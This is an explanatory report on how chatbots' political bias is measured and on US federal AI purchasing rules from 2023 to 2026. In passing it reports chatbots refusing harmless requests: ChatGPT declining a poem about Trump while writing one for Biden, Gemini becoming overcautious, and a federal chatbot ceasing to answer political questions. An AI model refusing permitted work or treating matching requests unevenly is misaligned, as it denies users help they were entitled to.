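A month later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a test that more closely resembled users' requests for poems about Biden and Trump. Fortune (2025) described the release as part of the same fight over "woke AI". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching a topic from opposite political sides. One pair was about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks included essays, stories and jokes as well as questions.

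The main measure, even-handedness, is whether a model helps equally with both requests in a pair. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic treated the four highest scores as practically equal.

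Anthropic's evaluation counted refusals separately from even-handedness. Grok almost never refused, while Sonnet refused 3% of requests, Opus 5% and Llama 9%. These totals don't show which side's requests were refused, but a repeat of the poem episode would show up in the even-handedness score, since a poem for Biden and a refusal for Trump would be a very uneven pair of responses. Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet in 35%. Anthropic originally published Sonnet's figure as 28% and later corrected it.

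Each company designed its own test, and each had already trained its models toward the ideal that its test rewards. Anthropic also ran Claude with its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins), which told it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic admitted that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the set-up. Gemini came first even without a system prompt, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic simply built a test for Claude to win.

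Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading, including of its own answers. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. They differed most over Llama. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Agreement also can't rule out a shared slant, because the two models would agree and both be wrong if both had learned to treat liberal wording as neutral.

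### Tests from outside the companies

One way to avoid that problem is to have people from both parties judge the answers. In 2025, for *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed about 10,000 Americans real answers from 24 models and asked whether the answers seemed slanted. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in most of the models. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, reports that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and that users trusted these answers more.

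The Washington Post put the study's questions to six newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, classified each answer by hand as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. He limited every answer to 30 words, far fewer than the original study allowed. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full percentages, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the model versions.

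| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya comes from Gab, a right-wing social media site that advertises the model's "conservative principles", yet Arya gave many more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. The evidence that Grok leans left is much weaker. Its percentages work out to 12 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones out of 30, a gap that could easily be chance. Mediaite counted Grok among the most balanced models, but Grok gave both sides in only about a quarter of its answers, and the rest happened to split roughly evenly between left and right.

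OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not resemble normal use. Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's score, because the Post asked each question five times and got fairly stable results. The instructions are a better explanation. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeated the test and then removed its restrictions one at a time.

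| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

In its system prompt, the Post also told the models to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. The analysis suggests that the word "essay" may have encouraged one-sided argument, although the differences between wordings were within the margin of error. The analysis counted a question as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This excluded, for example, the question of whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. An analyst can shape the result to some extent by choosing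 which questions to drop, but GPT-5.5's figure had already fallen below half its original level before any were dropped.

A lean to the left remained after all these changes. The analysis used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to rescore the answers for any preference between the sides. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its answers, though only 10.5% took a solidly left-wing position overall. For Claude the figures were 29.5% and zero. Removing the word limit mostly let GPT-5.5 mention conservative arguments before siding, often mildly, with the left.

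*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), by contrast, pushed models to take a position. It put eight models through 20 role-played dilemmas, such as whether to accept a halfway house in the neighborhood, and raised the pressure over four stages. Three judge models scored each response on ten values, five coded as liberal and five as conservative. Total scores could range from −100 on the right to +100 on the left. Seven models averaged between about 25 and 39, while Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8.

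Grok's lean to the right was not statistically significant because its score varied so much between scenarios. The paper also gives Grok scores of −17.8 and −22.7 elsewhere. The judges gave a deliberately balanced response an average of +15.5, so zero isn't the neutral point on this scale. Measured from +15.5, Claude, the least left-leaning of the seven, was about 9 points to the left, and Grok was about 23 points to the right.

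Part of the score also depends on how a model answers. Khetan and Khetan coded "moral certainty" as conservative and "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal, so a model that weighs both sides scores further left than a blunt one with the same policy preferences. In the paper's breakdown by value, nuance accounted for about a quarter of Claude's leftward total, and certainty accounted for more than 40% of Grok's rightward total. PoliticsBench is better evidence that Grok differs from the other models than that those models are as far left as their scores suggest.

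Grok has also stood out on political quizzes. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. Such quizzes still have the weaknesses critics found in the 2023 questionnaires.

### How the results fit together

GPT-5 scored 89% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, yet GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to the Post. These are different versions, but a single model could produce both figures because the tests measured different things. Anthropic mostly measured how well a model serves people on each side, while the Post measured which arguments it offers when it has little room for more than one. A model might write equally good essays for and against single-payer healthcare, but simply answer yes when asked in 30 words whether the country should adopt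 it.

OpenAI's figures are compatible with the Post's for a similar reason. OpenAI's estimate of under 0.01% covers all ChatGPT conversations, whereas the Post asked only about contested politics. OpenAI's grader would probably have marked down many of the Post's 30-word answers for one-sided coverage, but ordinary users rarely ask for answers that short.

Which result matters more depends on what a user wants. A conservative who wants a poem admiring Trump needs the equal treatment that Anthropic tested for, and the high scores on that test suggest that leading chatbots now mostly provide it. A voter who asks a chatbot what to think about taxes has more reason to worry about the lean that Westwood's team and the Post found. As one commenter on the LessWrong analysis pointed out, a model could present arguments from both sides every time and still always choose the left-wing policy. The rescoring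 suggests that GPT-5.5 often does a mild version of this.

### Whether balance costs accuracy

All these tests count imbalance as a fault, which some critics dispute. The Decoder objected that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding them would mean treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. Gemini, the most balanced model, was also the only one to offer an argument for military conquest. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and politics at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about" and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Many scholars argue that a middle position is itself political because it tends to favor whichever side is already stronger.

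Hall replied, in comments to the Post, that facts alone can't answer most political questions the way they can answer a question about the speed of light, because the answer also depends on a person's values. The Americans in his study preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. Their preference doesn't make neutral answers more accurate, but it counts against the idea that people only want a chatbot to agree with them.

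The Model Spec tries to draw a similar line. It tells the model to follow the evidence on factual questions and, on contested ones, to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. The model should not pretend to be neutral about whether genocide or slavery is wrong. By that standard, Gemini's even treatment of conquest looks like a failure of judgment. But many of GPT-5.5's one-sided answers are harder to defend as accurate. On three questions that evidence can inform but not settle, GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy, and argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support.

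Tariffs are a harder case. According to the LessWrong analysis, a model's criticism of tariffs reflects good evidence of harm, which most Republicans cited proudly before Trump. An answer that stayed the same for a decade could come to look left-wing only because the Republican Party had changed its position. But an estimate of what a tariff costs consumers doesn't establish whether protecting a particular industry is worth that cost. A chatbot can state the estimate firmly and still leave that choice to the user, but it would probably need more than 30 words.

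## From complaint to federal purchasing rules, 2023 to 2026

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order making political neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. Companies and researchers were still arguing about how to measure a chatbot's politics. About two and a half years earlier, ChatGPT had declined to write a poem admiring Trump, but the order's examples came from newer complaints by critics of "woke AI".

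### From xAI to the Missouri attorney general

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 to compete with the AI he disliked, and in April he told the Fox host Tucker Carlson that he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI". xAI released its chatbot, Grok, that November. Within weeks users were complaining that it gave left-leaning answers too, which Musk blamed on the web text it had learned from. Since xAI was set up to avoid this slant, a chatbot can probably acquire it without its developers intending it.

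In February 2024, conservatives got a stronger example than the poem from Google's Gemini chatbot. When users asked for pictures of historical people, it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and Founding Fathers who were not white. Google soon paused Gemini's pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. His explanation was much clearer about intent than anything OpenAI disclosed about the poem, because it showed that Google's staff had deliberately aimed for diversity, though they had not intended the pictures that resulted.

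In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, the Republican attorney general of Missouri, demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. He treated the ranking as a possible deception of consumers, but a ranking from best to worst is a judgment, which is hard to prove false. Unlike critics of the poem episode in 2023, who objected that ChatGPT wouldn't answer, Bailey objected that chatbots had answered, so a refusal would have been the safer response.

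### What the July 2025 order requires

Trump signed the executive order on 23 July and told his audience that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agency heads to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

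The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, to put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is missing or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

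The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent:

- a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures;
- a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races;
- a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The first example fits the Gemini episode, although the order names no company. Two of the three examples concern pictures, but the rules apply to language models, and agencies decide whether to extend them to other kinds of AI.

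The poem is not among the examples. It also does not appear in the budget office's later guidance, and Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, did not mention it when he defended the rules to a reporter in 2026. So there is no direct evidence that the poem led to the order. The second example resembles the poem complaint in that a model grants one request and refuses a matching one, but it concerns race rather than two politicians.

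It is unclear whether the 2023 refusal would have broken these rules. The first principle concerns factual answers, so it hardly applies to a poem. The second bars developers from encoding partisan judgments only when they do so intentionally, and the refusal was probably an accident of training. But the requirement that the model itself be neutral and nonpartisan doesn't depend on intent, and a strict official could have applied it to a chatbot that praised Biden and not Trump. OpenAI could have replied that nobody had manipulated the chatbot.

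The order defines DEI to include the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory", unconscious bias and systemic racism. All the dogmas it names come from one side of American politics, and some of the concepts, such as unconscious bias, are ordinary subjects of academic research. A model that described that research accurately might satisfy the order's first principle but violate its second.

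The order applies only to federal purchases and states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. It tells the budget office to allow for technical limits, avoid being too prescriptive and make exceptions for national security systems. Companies can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results, without handing over its weights, the numbers that training produces. If a model still doesn't comply after the company has had time to fix it, and the purchasing agency ends the contract for that reason, the company pays the cost of taking the system out of use.

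### The budget office's guidance

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to explain how agencies should apply it. OMB issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), turned the two principles mostly into documentation requirements. Every seller of a language model must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary document describing the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

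An agency can ask for more material if it thinks the planned use requires it, as it might for a chatbot used by the public. This may include system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the results of the company's own bias tests. OMB's example of such a test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", the method used in the poem screenshots. Agencies don't have to request these results, and OMB sets no score that a model must reach.

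Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must put the requirements into new contracts and, "to the extent practicable", into existing ones before extending them. They should also label the disclosure requirements as material to payment. The label matters because the False Claims Act lets the government recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly make false claims for federal money, and a false statement counts if it is material. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them where possible. The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

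In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supported the goal but thought the guidance was too weak to achieve it. Sellers would test their own models, and OMB had set no minimum level of detail for the summaries. Agencies could also leave existing contracts unchanged for a long time. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing outputs that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but the government went on expanding its use of Grok.

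If the principles are taken literally, Hickok's example is serious, because false claims about genocide are a much clearer failure of truth-seeking than a refused poem. The government could reply that xAI had since corrected the faults, or that its federal version behaved differently, but the public has no test results to verify either reply.

### The "woke" label for Anthropic

The next company Trump called "woke" was Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over a different issue. During contract negotiations, Anthropic asked that the military not use its systems to power fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon quickly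 designated the company a supply chain risk. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* reports that Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" because of its request. Lawsuits were still under way in July.

Neither of the disputed terms concerns how Claude answers political questions. The two principles are about what a model tells its users, whereas reluctance to build autonomous weapons, which someone could fairly call left-wing, is the company's position on how customers use its product. Claude also gave far fewer purely left-leaning answers than OpenAI's model in the Washington Post's test. The label is therefore poor evidence of political slant, but it does show that the word's meaning had broadened since 2023, when critics mostly used it for a chatbot's replies.

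### The contract clause of March and June 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, had to turn the principles into contract terms. It published a first draft on 6 March, soon after removing Anthropic from its contract programs. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the two events because the draft required suppliers to let the government use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose", one of the conditions Anthropic had resisted.

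GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the two principles. It copied the order's ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments but left out the exception for judgments the user had asked for. Read literally, the ban could have applied to a company that deliberately trained its chatbot to write a one-sided speech on request. The draft also let GSA test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it didn't have to disclose.

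Another provision came closer to the poem complaint than anything in the order. Under it, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A chatbot could not have refused to write a poem by citing a company policy against political content. But the provision was aimed at policies and expressly did not require retraining a model, so it would not have covered a refusal that came from training, as ChatGPT's probably did.

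GSA published a second draft on 17 June, which no longer named DEI. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) told contractors that the draft also removed the ban on refusals and the license for any lawful purpose. But the three lawyers found the neutrality rules stricter overall, because GSA had deleted "commercial efforts" and now required contractors to "ensure" compliance. The draft also listed the ways ideological content might get into a model's answers, including through the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. GSA would reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor.

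### The objections and the case for the rules

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the principles infeasible to implement. It argued that no company can guarantee that every answer from a probabilistic model will be accurate, and that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague for engineers to turn into technical measures. It also said that the draft required contractors to detect and reduce bias while seeming to forbid the filtering they would use to do so, and that many contractors resell another company's model and can't change it. The alliance wanted a duty of "commercially reasonable efforts", tests based on published benchmarks, and no liability for decommissioning costs. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies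 with major objections to the draft.

The point about probability rules out guaranteeing every answer, but an agency could still set a standard for many answers taken together. It could ask for a hundred poems about each party's politicians and set a maximum gap between the two refusal rates. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish measurements of this general kind. The objection to secret benchmarks is stronger. Since a company's models can look balanced on one test and lopsided on another, a supplier that doesn't know the test can't know whether it complies.

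Civil liberties groups worried more about who would apply the rules. In a joint comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn argued that undefined terms and undisclosed tests would let officials decide almost freely which models complied, and that developers would then adjust their models to please whichever administration was in power. They wanted GSA to delete the principles and keep the draft's privacy and security protections. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told NOTUS that ordinary users could be affected too, since a company that changes a model for the government may not want to maintain a separate one for everybody else.

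Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on AI policy for the Biden administration, went further and said the ambiguity was deliberate, so that the Trump administration could exert power without pushback. The drafting history only partly fits this. GSA made the duty stricter in June, but it had also asked for comments twice, and in October it withdrew much of the vague language.

Supporters argue that the government is a customer, and a buyer can normally specify what it wants. The order presents neutrality as an obligation on agencies not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. Thayer told NOTUS that the government was "just laying out the ground rules ahead of time" and that he didn't believe companies were confused about the meaning. He suggested asking whether an AI gives the same information as a textbook or shapes it toward a conclusion. That test is usable for the date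 of a battle or the text of a law but less helpful for taxes or the death penalty, and Americans also disagree about what textbooks should contain. Thayer conceded that the government needed to learn more about how to enforce neutrality.

Meanwhile, government pressure had begun to extend beyond purchasing. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, acting on a separate executive order from December 2025, proposed a policy statement warning that AI companies could break consumer protection law by steering their models' outputs, even to comply with a state law. The FTC singled out Colorado's AI law, which it said appeared to coerce companies into altering outputs for ideological ends. The FTC's approach resembles Bailey's in Missouri and is in tension with the reluctance to regulate the private market expressed in the July 2025 order.

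### The version that took effect in October

GSA released its final wording at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments.

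| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideological dogma | Banned, with DEI named | Banned, DEI not named | Ban mostly removed |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
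| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The clause now applies only to AI that the government is buying, not to tools a contractor uses internally. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of government-wide contracts on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

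Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah", which became the headline of Will (2026). She thought the change reflected how unworkable the requirement had been. But the order remains in force, and GSA could not repeal it. Contractors must still provide documents and test methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" if asked, even though the clause no longer lists the principles.

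GSA also kept the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what this meant and feared officials could use it to exclude content they disliked. The word "unsolicited" narrows it somewhat, since a poem praising Trump or Biden is solicited when a user asks for it. A bare refusal contains little or no ideology, but one that included an unprompted remark associating Trump with hate speech, as ChatGPT's sometimes did in 2023, might well count. Anex-Ries judged the final version less open to political misuse than the drafts, but noted that an administration could still read "objectivity" broadly.

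On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent purchasing officials templates for writing the Unbiased AI Principles into contracts and enforcing them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump's 'truth-seeking'*, reports that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the military adapt the language to the risk of the purchase. A company selling the same model to a civilian agency and to the Army could therefore face different wording about neutrality.

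### The government's own chatbot

The government has also faced this problem with a chatbot of its own. In 2026, a federal chatbot on America.gov gave answers that contradicted Trump when it launched, and it later stopped answering some political questions.

When a president makes a false claim, the order's first principle requires a model to contradict him if a user asks for the facts. Any such answer can look partisan to his supporters and so seem to conflict with the second principle. Declining to answer avoids the appearance of taking sides, but it withholds information that the first principle was supposed to make reliable. It can also introduce a slant if the chatbot avoids questions that embarrass one party more than the other.
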